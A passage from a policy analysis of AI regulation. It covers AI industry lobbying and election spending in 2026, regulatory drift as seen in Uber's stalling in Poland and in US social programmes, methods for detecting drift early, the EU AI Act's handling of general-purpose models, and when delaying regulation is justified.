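According to the Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026, 61 percent more than a year earlier. They have spent $37 million since the start of 2024, about half of it in 2026.

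The largest technology companies still spend more on lobbying than the AI labs. Meta spent $5.9 million in the same quarter, according to Gold's (2026) *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*, a Norwegian summary of a Financial Times report, covers the first half of the year. In that period OpenAI nearly doubled its spending to $2.22 million and Anthropic nearly tripled its own to $3.53 million, while Google and Microsoft spent about as much as in earlier years, roughly $6.5 million and $5 million.

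These totals show that Washington matters more to AI companies than it used to, but they don't show what the companies want from it. Federal disclosure forms list the bills and subjects a lobbyist worked on, but not which side the client took. Companies also lobby on government contracts, data centres and export rules, so much of the money may be unrelated to safety legislation. The Project On Government Oversight itself notes that some companies favour more oversight.

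### The 2026 election funds

Election spending is more informative, because the funds state their aims. Most of the visible money went through super PACs, which may raise and spend unlimited sums if they don't coordinate with candidates. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) describes two rival networks. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. Its largest donors include the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, together with his wife, Anna. Public First wants stronger safeguards and gets substantial support from Anthropic. Each network has one arm for Republicans and one for Democrats.

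Leading the Future's donors are thus paying to end federal inaction, which leaves AI rules to the states. They want Congress to take that power away. *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026) adds that funds on this side aimed to punish lawmakers who push state rules. *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026) reported that both sides were spending on state contests too.

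Published totals differ because they count different things. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) puts gifts from AI developers, executives and investors at more than $180 million, including gifts to "dark money" groups, which do not disclose their donors. AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to a tracker that Stan cites. Some of the difference is money not yet spent, including just over $20 million held by Leading the Future.

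The most expensive contest was the Democratic primary in June for New York's 12th congressional district. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the state's frontier safety law, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future could count Bores's loss as a win, but it did not get a nominee who opposed safety rules.

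The network's most expensive effort in a competitive race failed in November. Super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million on Darline Graham, the Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina, who lost to Annie Andrews, the Democrat who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most Republicans whom either network supported in the closest races also lost, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

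A super PAC can have a high success rate because it backs candidates who were already likely to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) gives the example of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, whose spokesman said it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. By White's count, it won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones, or 56 percent. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats, so a high success rate would be weak evidence of its influence. An earlier count in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side with crypto or AI money had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be called.

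These losses do not settle whether the money works. White argues that much of the crypto funds' leverage comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If the same is true of AI, a fund can keep a bill from being introduced without winning a seat, and there would be no record of it. Evidence of this would be a legislator who dropped a proposal after a fund threatened to spend against them. Visible defeats should weaken that fear. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working, and Sledge (2026) reported in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that the super PACs were changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash.

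### What voters want

Rouhandeh (2026), in *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms*, cites a September CNN poll in which more than 75 percent of respondents had fears and concerns about the growth of AI. The article also reports that seven in ten Americans oppose building data centres locally.

Neither figure measures demand for a particular law. Someone who worries about AI taking jobs may have no view on audits of frontier models. People also weigh AI against other issues, and it was rarely the main topic of the campaign, according to Klaassen, Klonick and Smith. A poll can support the claim that people would welcome some action, but it isn't enough to show that the absence of a law is a nondecision.

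Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI told the Project On Government Oversight that the public demands accountability but "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". The Bores race contradicts his claim about money, since the side that wanted safeguards outspent the other by nearly two to one. The spending doesn't split neatly by party either. By Rouhandeh's figures, groups promoting AI spent $18.5 million on Republicans and $11 million on Democrats, while sceptical groups spent $9 million attacking Republicans and less than $1 million attacking Democrats.

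The fourth step is awkward for both camps. Some of the best-documented efforts to stop federal AI legislation came from people who want more regulation, namely the state attorneys general who opposed the 2025 ban and the safety group that advertised against preemption in 2026. Speaker Johnson's refusal to schedule a vote in September is also on record. Showing that a donor to Leading the Future persuaded him would take more than the donation, such as a letter, a record of a meeting or a witness.

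### How Uber profited from delay in Poland

Research on online platforms offers better evidence that companies can profit from delay and help to cause it. In *Stalling the State*, Mazur and Serafin (2022) asked how Uber grew so fast in Poland when taxi laws should have made that difficult. They chose Uber because other platforms had copied its way of dealing with regulators. Their sources were court judgments, parliamentary debates, official statements, press reports, drivers' Facebook groups, and observations and interviews at the trials of Uber drivers in Cracow between November 2016 and June 2017. Watching the trials was important because judgments seldom explain why a case took so long.

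They identified five ways of stalling:

- Uber disputed how the law classified it. It registered its Polish company as an advertising intermediary and a few weeks later as a business consultancy, and denied that it provided transport.
- It used up officials' time. When inspectors in Cracow booked rides to catch unlicensed drivers, Uber deactivated their apps and restricted their credit cards.
- It dragged out trials. Uber paid for drivers' lawyers, who asked courts to get information from Uber's Polish company. Weeks later the company would answer that it only did advertising. One judge refused such a request because its only aim was to prolong the trial.
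- It helped to delay new rules. When the infrastructure ministry proposed a law in 2017, Uber agreed that regulation was necessary, criticised the details and called for more dialogue.
- It took its time to comply. It asked for a longer transition than the planned 30 days and got 90. A pandemic law then extended the deadline, and Uber complied on September 30, 2020.

Uber entered Poland in 2014 and claimed 350,000 users there in late 2016 and 4.5 million in 2021. By then it could tell ministers that it was part of everyday life, an advantage that Mazur and Serafin call platform power. The law parliament passed in April 2019 was also milder than the 2017 proposal, since it dropped the option for large cities to make drivers pass an exam.

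Parts of the Polish state helped Uber. Jarosław Gowin, a deputy prime minister, had failed to deregulate taxis in 2012 after drivers protested. Five years later he got much the same result by holding up the infrastructure ministry's bill. In October 2018, a week after the ministry published another proposal, the US ambassador wrote to the minister to oppose it and added by hand, "please don't make such a far reaching mistake". The leaked letter has a known author, date and target, but it does not prove that the ministry gave way because of it, since Uber and Gowin were also pressing for the same outcome.

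Mazur and Serafin say that stalling contributed to Uber's growth but was not sufficient to cause it. They rely partly on Uber's own user figures, and they chose a country where Uber succeeded. Uber lost its regulatory battles in some other countries, and Mazur and Serafin recommend studying cases where stalling failed. Investors subsidised Uber's low fares, which would probably have attracted many riders even under stricter rules. The losers were the licensed taxi drivers, who had paid for their licences while Uber's drivers worked without them.

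Companies outside AI have gained from regulatory delay. The European Commission opened an investigation into Google's shopping search in 2010 and fined the company €2.42 billion in 2017, but by then Google had entrenched its position. EU auditors found that competition cases took four years on average, partly because companies answered requests for information four to eight months late, and in some cases a year and a half late.

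AI developers could gain from delay in the same way, by adding users while the rules stay unsettled. The EU's postponement also helps some of them because high-risk systems sold before the new dates can remain exempt. But platform power also requires loyal users. More than 600,000 people in London signed a petition to save Uber, whereas most Americans in the CNN poll were worried about AI. *Platform power and regulatory capture in digital governance* traces what Google and Meta did about the EU's Digital Services Act between 2020 and 2022, and argues that they exploited their information advantage over regulators. They gained by influencing a new law rather than stopping it. AI developers may be more likely to follow this pattern, since they know far more about their models than any official does.

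### Share prices after the November elections

Share prices could in principle be used to estimate what inaction is worth to AI companies. If investors think these companies profit from the absence of a federal law, prices should fall when a law becomes more likely. Technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the elections, and Klaassen, Klonick and Smith present this as the market's response to the new Congress.

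The timing only weakly supports that reading. The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months...* (2026) reported that the Nasdaq index fell 5.5 percent on November 5, two days after the vote, to about 12 percent below its October record, so more than half of the fall from the record had happened before that day. An index of chip makers lost more than 10 percent in October and again in November, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month...* (2026). Investors may have expected a Democratic victory, which would explain some of the earlier decline, but Reuters's *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026) listed the financing of AI projects and doubtful returns on AI spending as worries alongside the election.

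On the same night that Democrats won Congress, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Nvidia would lose sales if construction slowed, whatever Congress did about model safety, so we can't tell from its share price how much investors were reacting to each result.

A cleaner test would compare companies that a particular bill would regulate with similar companies that it would not, over a day or two when the bill's prospects changed and little else did. The Senate's vote of July 1, 2025, against the ban on state laws could provide such a test. The result would still need interpretation. Facebook's shares fell 6.77 percent when the Cambridge Analytica privacy scandal broke in March 2018, yet they were near their highest price in a year when the company received a $5 billion fine for it in July 2019. Mazur and Serafin infer that large fines hardly threaten such companies,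 but investors may also have expected the fine for months and been relieved that it was no worse. Even a well-designed test could show only what inaction was worth to a company, which is the second step of the procedure, not the fourth.

### How losers respond

Galvin and Hacker studied the people hurt by drift, while other studies mostly look at the winners who defend it. They chose two American programmes that had shrunk and two that had grown, and in each pair drift had ended in reform for one programme.

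| Case | What drift did | Established groups | New groups | Second-best route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labour law (1935) | Shrank protection; no reform | Unions campaigned for workers outside unions, as in the Fight for $15 | Organisations for immigrants, domestic workers and others whom unions seldom reached | State employment laws |
| Health care (from 1965) | Shrank coverage; reform in 2010 | Industrial unions defended insurance through employers | Campaigns for tax-financed insurance for everyone | State reforms, above all in Massachusetts |
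| Welfare (1935) | Enlarged the programme; reform in 1996 | Welfare rights and children's groups went on the defensive | Conservative "pro-family" groups | State experiments under federal waivers |
| Disability insurance (1956) | Enlarged the programme; no reform | Business groups mostly stopped opposing it | Disability rights advocates on the left and right | The Americans with Disabilities Act of 1990 |

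In all four cases, established groups had to adapt, and new groups formed around people the old ones served badly. Both had to work around the drifting rule because it stayed in force.

Labour law is the clearest example. Congress last revised the 1935 act in 1959, and the share of private-sector workers in unions fell from about a third in the 1940s to 6.4 percent in 2018. Reform bills had majorities in both chambers in 1992 and 1994 but died by filibuster. The Supreme Court had also read the act as barring most state rules on union organising. Advocates therefore turned to state laws on pay and working conditions, which give rights to individual workers. This helped, but some union contracts require private arbitration, which can keep members from using their new state rights, and unions and the newer organisations compete for the same money.

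Groups that gain from inaction can come to support reform, as happened in US health care. Insurers, hospitals and drug makers had done well from the old system for decades. By the 2000s, employers were dropping coverage, hospitals had more unpaid bills and a government insurance plan looked possible. A compromise became safer for these industries than further delay. The 2010 law kept employer-based insurance because so many of the law's supporters depended on it.

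All four cases involve large, long-lasting drift, so they cannot show whether the groups would have formed without it, and Galvin and Hacker do not claim that drift alone produced these reactions. They also found a weaker form of the same pattern in housing, where the drift was milder. Lenders in the 1970s treated women as poor credit risks although more and more women had jobs. Women's groups turned to regulators and courts as well as Congress, and the results included the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974.

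### Second-best routes for AI

People who want AI rules have also gone around Congress. State laws are the closest match to the four cases. They cover only some of the country, but unlike lawsuits, they can require safeguards before anyone gets hurt. Labour law shows the risk of preemption, because workers lost their most direct alternative where federal law was old and also barred the states from acting. State AI laws have survived so far because Congress has neither regulated frontier models nor blocked the states.

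These laws have changed what companies ask for, much as the worsening system changed what insurers asked for before 2010. Federal inaction burdened developers little when states were also inactive, but it has become a nuisance now that states are passing laws. Leading the Future's campaign for a national rulebook makes sense as a response. But companies are funding opposite sides, which makes it harder for supporters of preemption to pass a law. This split would hurt the industry less if it were defending the status quo, since Galvin and Hacker point out that even divided opponents can usually stop a reform.

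Lawsuits give individuals a remedy and can force companies to disclose documents. Like state employment laws, they work case by case and rely on people who have the money, time and knowledge to bring a claim. Established bodies have adapted, as attorneys general did when they applied old deception statutes to chatbots, and new groups such as Tech Justice Law have formed.

Data centre votes are the furthest from the original problem. Town voters can decide what gets built on local land but have no say over how companies test their models. Many who voted no were probably thinking of electricity bills or water, which the vote could affect directly. It did little for people worried about jobs or dangerous models, because a company can build elsewhere and release the same model. The 40 results are therefore strong evidence of opposition to data centres but weak evidence of demand for AI legislation.

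The AI groups are also much younger than the new labour organisations, which emerged only after decades of drift in labour law. Many AI campaigns began soon after the technology became popular, and they are responding at least as much to AI itself as to the failure of old rules, so it is too early to say whether they will develop in the same way.

### When drift enlarges a programme

In two of Galvin and Hacker's cases, drift expanded protection for ordinary people, whereas the usual account has powerful interests quietly shrinking it. The number of families on the main cash welfare programme quintupled between 1962 and 1995. The share of the workforce receiving disability insurance rose from 0.18 percent in 1957 to 4.7 percent in 2016, as the workforce aged and more women took jobs that qualified them for it. Officials also reinterpreted the eligibility rules, so some of this growth was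 conversion. The main gainers were people with low incomes or disabilities, most of whom had done nothing to bring the growth about.

The losers were taxpayers, who each paid a little more and hardly organised. Business groups had opposed disability insurance from the start, but its growth cost them too little for them to keep fighting it.

The EU's compute threshold also covers more models over time, and developers of older or weaker models now have duties that lawmakers probably meant for the leading developers. The companies that lose from this can each measure their costs, so they have more reason than the taxpayers did to ask for a change. If the Commission raises the threshold, it will be easy to show that these developers gained, but a claim that they caused the change will still need separate evidence.

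## Detecting drift early

People usually notice drift after somebody has come to depend on it. Employers had built their health plans around the 1974 exemption before most states realized how much it limited them, and Uber grew in Poland for six years before it complied with the taxi rules. To notice drift sooner, an analyst needs to forecast how long a rule will keep working and how long changing it would take.

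### What to record

For each rule worth watching, write down:

1. Its purpose, with evidence from the time of its adoption.
2. The quantity its trigger depends on, such as computing power, a price, a number of vehicles or a way of using a product.
3. How fast that quantity is moving. One measurement gives only a level, so this takes at least two.
4. How long each way of updating the rule takes, judged by past cases.

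| Rule | Purpose | Quantity to watch | What is known about its speed | Ways to update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU compute threshold | Extra duties for the most advanced models | Compute needed to train a model of a given ability | Falls about threefold a year, perhaps much faster | The Commission can change the figure itself; otherwise an amending law |
| UK Online Safety Act 2023 | Protect people, above all children, from harm on online services | Share of online activity that consists of talking to a chatbot | Eight in ten children and two-thirds of adults now use chatbots | Regulations by ministers, since April 2026; otherwise a new Act |
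| US cap on exempt vehicles | Let makers try out unusual designs in small numbers | Cars without a steering wheel that makers want to sell | Depends on makers' plans, which are mostly private | An act of Congress; attempts since 2017 have failed |

The British figures come from *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), a news release from Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator. They measure chatbot use in general, including some chatbots that the Act already covers, so they set an upper limit on the size of the gap.

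### Time to failure and time to update

Suppose that a rule has a coverage of 90 percent, meaning that it reaches nine-tenths of the cases its makers had in mind, and that it loses 15 percentage points a year. The analyst decides that a rule with less than 60 percent coverage has failed. The time to failure is

(90 − 60) ÷ 15 = 2 years, or 24 months

The Commission proposed the AI Act on April 21, 2021, and the Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, about 39 months later. A new law that took as long, even if the Commission proposed it on the day of the forecast, would arrive

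39 − 24 = 15 months

too late. The 2026 amendment, which mainly postponed the high-risk rules, took about eight months from proposal to entry into force. An amendment at that speed would arrive with 16 months to spare. The alarm should go off when the time to failure is shorter than the time to update, so for this rule it has already gone off for a new law but not for an amendment.

Both examples are unusual. According to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2024), EU laws completed between 2019 and 2024 took an average of 17 months if the Parliament and the Council agreed at first reading, and 39 months if they needed a second. The AI Act passed at first reading but took more than twice the first-reading average. The table compares all three speeds with different rates of loss, starting from 90 percent.

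| Coverage lost per year | Months until 60 percent | Amendment in 8 months | Average first-reading law, 17 months | Law as slow as the AI Act, 39 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 36 | 28 to spare | 19 to spare | 3 late |
| 15 points | 24 | 16 to spare | 7 to spare | 15 late |
| 30 points | 12 | 4 to spare | 5 late | 27 late |

The same arithmetic gives the coverage at which lawmakers have to start. With a loss of 15 points a year, an amendment that takes eight months has to begin by the time coverage falls to

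60 + 15 × (8 ÷ 12) = 70 percent

The figure is about 81 percent for an average first-reading law and about 109 percent for a law as slow as the AI Act. The second figure is impossible, because lawmakers would have had to start replacing the rule before it took effect.

The times to update in the table are probably too short. A law that has entered into force may not yet bind anyone. The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models began 51 months after the proposal, and its duties for hiring software will begin after 79. The 2026 amendment moved quickly because negotiators faced a deadline and most of it concerned dates. Changing which companies a law covers would probably take longer to negotiate. The official averages also include only completed procedures, so they leave out proposals such as the AI Liability Directive, which the Commission put forward in 2022 and withdrew in 2025.

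This last problem is much worse in the United States, where most bills never pass. If a bill has a 12 percent chance in each two-year Congress, as in the invented example with six veto points, supporters who reintroduce it every time will wait an average of about 17 years. An analyst of a federal rule should write down how likely an update is and check whether agencies or states offer a quicker route.

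The EU compute threshold shows how quickly a threshold can fail. If its purpose was to cover every model as capable as those of 2023, its coverage fell from 100 percent in December 2023 to roughly 60 percent in mid-2025, or about 27 points a year, before its duties began to apply in August 2025. If its purpose was to keep up with the frontier, the problem was rising excess, so a watch list needs a maximum for excess as well as a minimum for coverage.

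### Early signs and where to find them

Few rules have data this good. For the rest, analysts have to rely on indirect signs, each of which can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Where to look | Example | Innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators ask for powers they lack | Annual reports, evidence to parliaments, guidance on what a law leaves out | Ofcom on chatbots, 2025 | Agencies often want more power |
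| Courts or officials stretch old terms | Judgments, guidance, "case by case" policies | Product liability for chatbots | General law is adapting as it should |
| Exemptions rise | Registers, exemption requests, cut-off dates | High-risk systems on sale before December 2027 | The exempt products will soon disappear |
| Officials extend deadlines repeatedly | Official journals, work programmes of standards bodies | European AI standards, due first in April and then in August 2025 | The first deadline was unrealistic |
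| Incident reports grow | Incident databases, complaints, court filings | Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide | More people use the product, or reporting has improved |
| Companies set the standard themselves | Usage policies, codes of practice, safety frameworks | The EU code of practice for general-purpose models | Lawmakers intended it |

The last example is mild, because officials helped to organise the code. But the European Parliamentary Research Service notes that following the code does not create the legal presumption of compliance that a formal standard would.

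Definitions can also prove unclear before any case reaches a court. The AI Act puts some duties on providers of AI models and others on providers of AI systems, and treats a model as a component of a system. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (March 2026) proposed a framework for distinguishing the two. When scholars have to work out what a two-year-old law's basic terms refer to, it is worth checking whether companies and officials are reading them differently.

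Several of these signs appeared in Britain. The Online Safety Act covers services on which users share material with each other, search services and pornography. In November 2025, *AI chatbots tackled 'case by case' under UK online safety law* (Figueiredo, 2025) reported Ofcom's admission that ChatGPT and similar products fell into a grey area. A month later, Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) stated that the Act doesn't cover a chatbot that talks only to its own user, doesn't search several websites and can't produce pornography. Ofcom added that any change to its powers was up to the government and Parliament.

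Ofcom acknowledged that it lacked the power to act against a tool in Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, that made fake nude images of people. *AI Chatbots Facing Tighter Rules Under New Laws* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Stephenson Harwood, describes the response, two Acts that became law at the end of April 2026. They let ministers extend the Online Safety Act to more AI services by regulation, without another Act, and restrict children's access to online services. The first power covers only illegal content and the use of AI to commit serious offences, so harmful but lawful chatbot answers can still escape it.

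Parliament took about four months after Ofcom's list to create a quicker way to update the law, but the government has taken longer to use it. According to the UK government's *Government seeks views to help plug gaps in laws for AI chatbots* (2026), a seven-week consultation on closing the gap opened on December 8, 2026, so new rules cannot arrive before 2027. A watch list should record how long officials take to use a power, because the legal minimum time is much shorter.

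### A test on the AI Act

A method for early detection should be tested on a case whose outcome is known. The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act had no chapter on general-purpose models, and lawmakers added one during the negotiations. The proposal's text went out of date in the same way a law does through drift, though this is not a pure case of drift because the proposal was not yet law.

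The proposed AI Act sorted AI systems by the purpose their makers intended. A model that can draft a contract, answer medical questions and write code has no single purpose, so it fits none of the categories. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compare classifying such models this way to fitting a square peg into a round hole.

Outsiders saw the problem within four months of the draft's publication. In August 2021, Clarke, Whittlestone and colleagues used OpenAI's language model GPT-3 as an example in *Submission of Feedback to the European Commission's Proposal for a Regulation* (2021). They warned that nobody could tell whether its developer or a company adapting it for, say, legal decisions would have to comply, and urged the Commission to settle this before such systems dominated the market. ChatGPT appeared nearly sixteen months later. In October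 2021, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties also used GPT-3 as its example in *A serious loophole in Europe's draft AI Regulation?* (2021), a letter to the member of the European Parliament in charge of the file. It traced the problem to the draft's definition of AI, which relied on "a given set of human-defined objectives" and so left out systems with indeterminate uses.

The governments noticed too, but at first they moved to exempt general-purpose systems. A Council of the EU progress report of November 22, 2021, recognised that the developer of such a system might have little influence over whether the final product complied. A week later, a compromise draft, the Council's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), added an Article 52a under which selling a general-purpose system "should not trigger any of the requirements". The list of signs includes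 new exemptions, and this was a large one.

The exemption for general-purpose AI in Article 52a of the draft EU AI Act lasted less than six months. In May 2022 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, argued that the Act should cover general-purpose systems by default because they spread to new uses much faster than the EU can adopt new laws. Open Future's *Future of Life Institute’s paper on GPAI* (2022) summarises the argument, which compares how long rules take to fail with how long they take to update, but gives no figures. That same month France, which then chaired the Council, proposed deleting Article 52a and giving some duties to developers of systems that others might put to high-risk uses, according to Open Future's *French presidency proposal to include GPAI in scope* (2022).

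ChatGPT came out on November 30, 2022. Six days later the Council adopted its position on the AI Act, which left the Commission to adapt the duties for general-purpose systems afterwards (Agence Europe, *Artificial intelligence, EU Council adopts its position for future interinstitutional negotiations*). Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) recount what followed in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*. ChatGPT had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023, and its popularity surprised legislators. The Parliament's text of June 2023 was the first to take full account of ChatGPT. France, Germany, Italy and Spain resisted the Parliament's approach in the autumn, and the institutions settled on a separate set of duties on December 8, 2023, after 36 hours of talks.

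So the gap in the definition, the product that would expose it and the question of who should comply were all visible in 2021. Three other things are clear only in hindsight:

- **The date.** The time-to-failure formula assumes a steady loss, and nobody could have drawn a line through 2021 data that led to 100 million users in two months. Early signs gave the direction of the change and the weak point in the text.
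- **The form.** In 2021 most people who met GPT-3 met it inside another company's product. Article 52a put the duties on whoever gave the system a purpose, which was a reasonable rule for that market. It looks like a blunder because ChatGPT sold the general-purpose system directly to the public.
- **Which warnings would matter.** Clarke and colleagues also worried about companies that would use AI to reach an insight, destroy the model and let people apply the result, and they named MuZero, a game-playing system from DeepMind, beside GPT-3. Neither became a major issue in the negotiations. A reader in 2021 had no sure way to pick out the sentence about GPT-3.

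Most of the signs in the table could not have appeared, because courts and regulators do not apply a proposal. The useful evidence was a consultation response that named a real product and the proposed wording that would not cover it. Such responses belong on the list, and they are easy to find because governments usually publish them.

The EU was also lucky that the AI Act took so long. If it had taken the average 17 months, it would have been finished in September 2022, two months before ChatGPT was released. Lawmakers would then have needed an amending law to make the changes they made during negotiations. A text still under discussion can be updated in weeks, so the best time to look for drift is before a rule is adopted.

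### False alarms

Alarms will often be wrong, because most rules are not about to fail. Suppose that 10 of 100 rules on a watch list will fail within the next few years, and that a certain sign appears for 80 percent of those and for 20 percent of the rest. These figures are invented. The sign then appears for 8 failing rules and 18 sound ones, so an alarm is right only

8 ÷ (8 + 18) = 31 percent

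of the time. Waiting for two signs improves this. If they are independent, both appear for 6.4 of the failing rules and 3.6 of the sound ones, and the alarm is right 64 percent of the time. The price is that the list now misses 3.6 of the ten failures instead of 2. In practice the gain is smaller, because one scandal can produce a wave of complaints, press reports and a regulator's request for powers in the same month.

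Forecasts also cause false alarms, because their ranges can be as wide as the one Erben and colleagues gave for the EU threshold. An analyst with such a range should calculate the time to failure at both ends. If even the slow estimate is shorter than the time needed to update, the alarm is reliable. If only the fast estimate is shorter, the analyst should measure again soon.

Incident counts are hard to interpret without the number of users. If reports of harm from chatbots double and the number of users also doubles, reported harm per user has stayed the same. But a rule may still be failing, because twice as many people now need a protection it does not give.

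An alarm should therefore lead to a small step, such as a new estimate of coverage or a draft amendment kept ready. Amending a law because of a single sign would produce many unnecessary laws, some worse than those they replaced. Ignoring every sign until the harm is beyond doubt would also be a mistake. McConnell and 't Hart note that it is much easier in hindsight to tell whether an organisation's neglect of an issue was a necessary saving of time and resources or a failure. This is a good reason to record at the time why nobody acted on an alarm.

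### What European experts expected

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence on what keeps a rule working. It reports a Policy Delphi on European AI rules, run in the spring and summer of 2024. In a Delphi study, researchers question the same experts repeatedly and let them revise their answers after seeing the group's. A Policy Delphi is meant to bring out disagreements and options rather than consensus. The researchers invited 203 people, and 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds.

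Of the 22 experts in the first round, 18 thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop too fast for governments over the next ten years and leave gaps in regulation. About a third thought the AI Act's approach of sorting uses by risk was likely to be future-proof, and the largest group was neutral.

In the second round, the researchers asked what would keep the Act up to date. The table shows how many of the 18 respondents rated each factor somewhat or very important.

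| Factor | Respondents out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Enough resources for the EU's AI Office and national authorities | 15 |
| Updates by the Commission under powers in the Act | 14 |
| A definition of AI that does not depend on a particular technology | 11 |
| The risk-based approach | 11 |
| Standards written with industry | 10 |
| Sandboxes, where companies test products under supervision | 9 |

Ojanen and colleagues conclude that future-proofing depends more on enforcement and political commitment than on drafting. If so, a coverage figure can be misleading, because a rule that still reaches 90 percent of cases on paper protects few people if the authority has no staff to enforce it. A watch list should therefore also record the enforcer's budget and number of cases. One respondent added that the Act includes ways to change it but that EU updates had been slow in the past, which is another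 reason to use past update times.

Eighty percent of the experts also opposed relying on industry self-regulation. Only two people from industry answered in the first round and one in the second, and Ojanen and colleagues accept that this may have increased the panel's faith in formal rules. The study also departed from the usual Delphi procedure. Seven of the 19 people in the second round were new, and nobody received the full first-round results to reconsider, so the answers are closer to two linked surveys than to a view the experts reached after weighing one another's arguments. With 18 respondents, the gap between 15 and 14 is not meaningful, but the gap between 15 and 9 probably is. The experts also answered before any of the Act's rules applied, so they were predicting its problems.

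### Who would keep the watch list

The regulator that enforces a rule sees the signs of drift first. Ofcom could list the chatbots beyond its reach because its job is to apply the Act's definitions. But a regulator has a conflict of interest, since a finding of drift can support a request for more power or expose its own poor enforcement. Some experts in the Policy Delphi wanted the AI Office to have a mandate to scan for new technologies, which would give it better information but wouldn't remove this conflict.

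Large organisations also lose warnings internally. McConnell and 't Hart cite research showing that hierarchies tend to hide unwelcome facts from the people at the top and that specialised units guard information from one another. In one of their examples, the CIA did not act on the threat from al-Qaeda before the attacks of September 11, 2001, because it was still organised around the Cold War. A list that an official compiles for her superiors is subject to the same pressures, but if the list is published, outsiders can notice when an entry disappears.

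In 2021, Clarke and colleagues proposed adding horizon-scanning experts to the European board that advises on the Act, creating a European database of AI incidents, and setting fixed dates for considering revisions. They also proposed letting users, unions, competitors and whistle-blowers complain directly to the authorities, which would have helped reveal problems in systems that no official was watching.

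A parliament's research service or a national audit office would be better placed than the regulator to keep the list, because neither gains powers or is embarrassed when a rule turns out to have drifted. The European Parliamentary Research Service already publishes some of the needed information, including the average time EU laws take and a record of missed deadlines under the AI Act. It would have to add a coverage estimate for each important rule, with the date and method. For the compute threshold, it could start from Epoch AI's public database, though companies hold most of the information on their unreleased models and on how people use the released ones.

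## Deciding when to wait and how to write rules that force a decision

A warning that a rule is drifting doesn't settle whether anyone should change it. Leaving it alone can be the right choice, but officials who neglected an issue can later claim that they chose to wait. Five questions help to tell a sound proposal to wait from an excuse:

1. What information will arrive, and when? A safety study that reports in June counts. "We need to know more" does not.
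2. Could the information change the decision? If lawmakers would pass the same rule whatever the study found, they gain nothing by waiting for it.
3. How much harm will happen in the meantime, and can anyone repair it?
4. Will the choice still be open afterwards, or will users, investors and exempt products have closed it?
5. Who will act when the information arrives, and how likely are they to succeed? A plan to wait for evidence and then pass a law is only as good as the chance of passing the law.

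### Reasons to wait and reasons not to

Lawmakers who act later usually know more. Carvão and colleagues warn that detailed rules for a new technology can freeze early assumptions into law and entrench established companies. Firms may also design around a bad rule in ways that leave the risk in place but harder to see. Waiting also keeps options open, because a legislature can still regulate next year, while a rule is hard to repeal once companies have paid to comply with it and auditors make a living from it.

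But waiting can also close off options. A rule adopted next year won't help someone a product injures this year. Companies and customers come to depend on the gap in regulation, as they did with Uber in Poland. If a law exempts products already on sale, each month of delay adds products it may never cover.

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described the problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but don't know what its effects will be. By the time they know, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. In one of his examples, a British Royal Commission in the early 1900s thought the most serious problem with cars was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. By the time people understood what cars did to cities and to the air, whole towns had grown up around them.

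Ojanen and colleagues think Collingridge's dilemma is perhaps most apparent with AI. The dilemma describes drawbacks to acting early and to acting late, so it doesn't favour either. Collingridge advised preferring choices that are easy to correct. People are also seldom completely ignorant early on. In 2021, for example, outsiders saw that the EU's draft AI Act did not fit general-purpose models, although they could not have predicted when ChatGPT would appear.

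The case for acting early is strongest when harm spreads. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI to a pandemic, in which closing borders helps most before anyone has complete information and may achieve little later. They argue that the cost of early safeguards is often roughly fixed, while the harm from delay can multiply as failures pass from one connected system to another. They would therefore let regulators tighten a safety standard on interim test results. Their argument is about connected systems, such as AI that runs a power grid or trades shares, and they say that a system in a closed setting probably poses a less severe risk. They don't measure how fast AI failures spread in practice.

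Sponsors of bills often say that time is running out. In a press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Rep. Scott Peters said of the FRONTIER Act, the July 2026 House bill on frontier developers, that "the window to get AI policy right is closing." Readers can test such a claim by asking what will be harder in a year. For this bill, a plausible answer is that every new state law makes a single national standard harder to agree on. That matters to supporters of a national standard but not to people who prefer state laws.

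### Acting now or in a year

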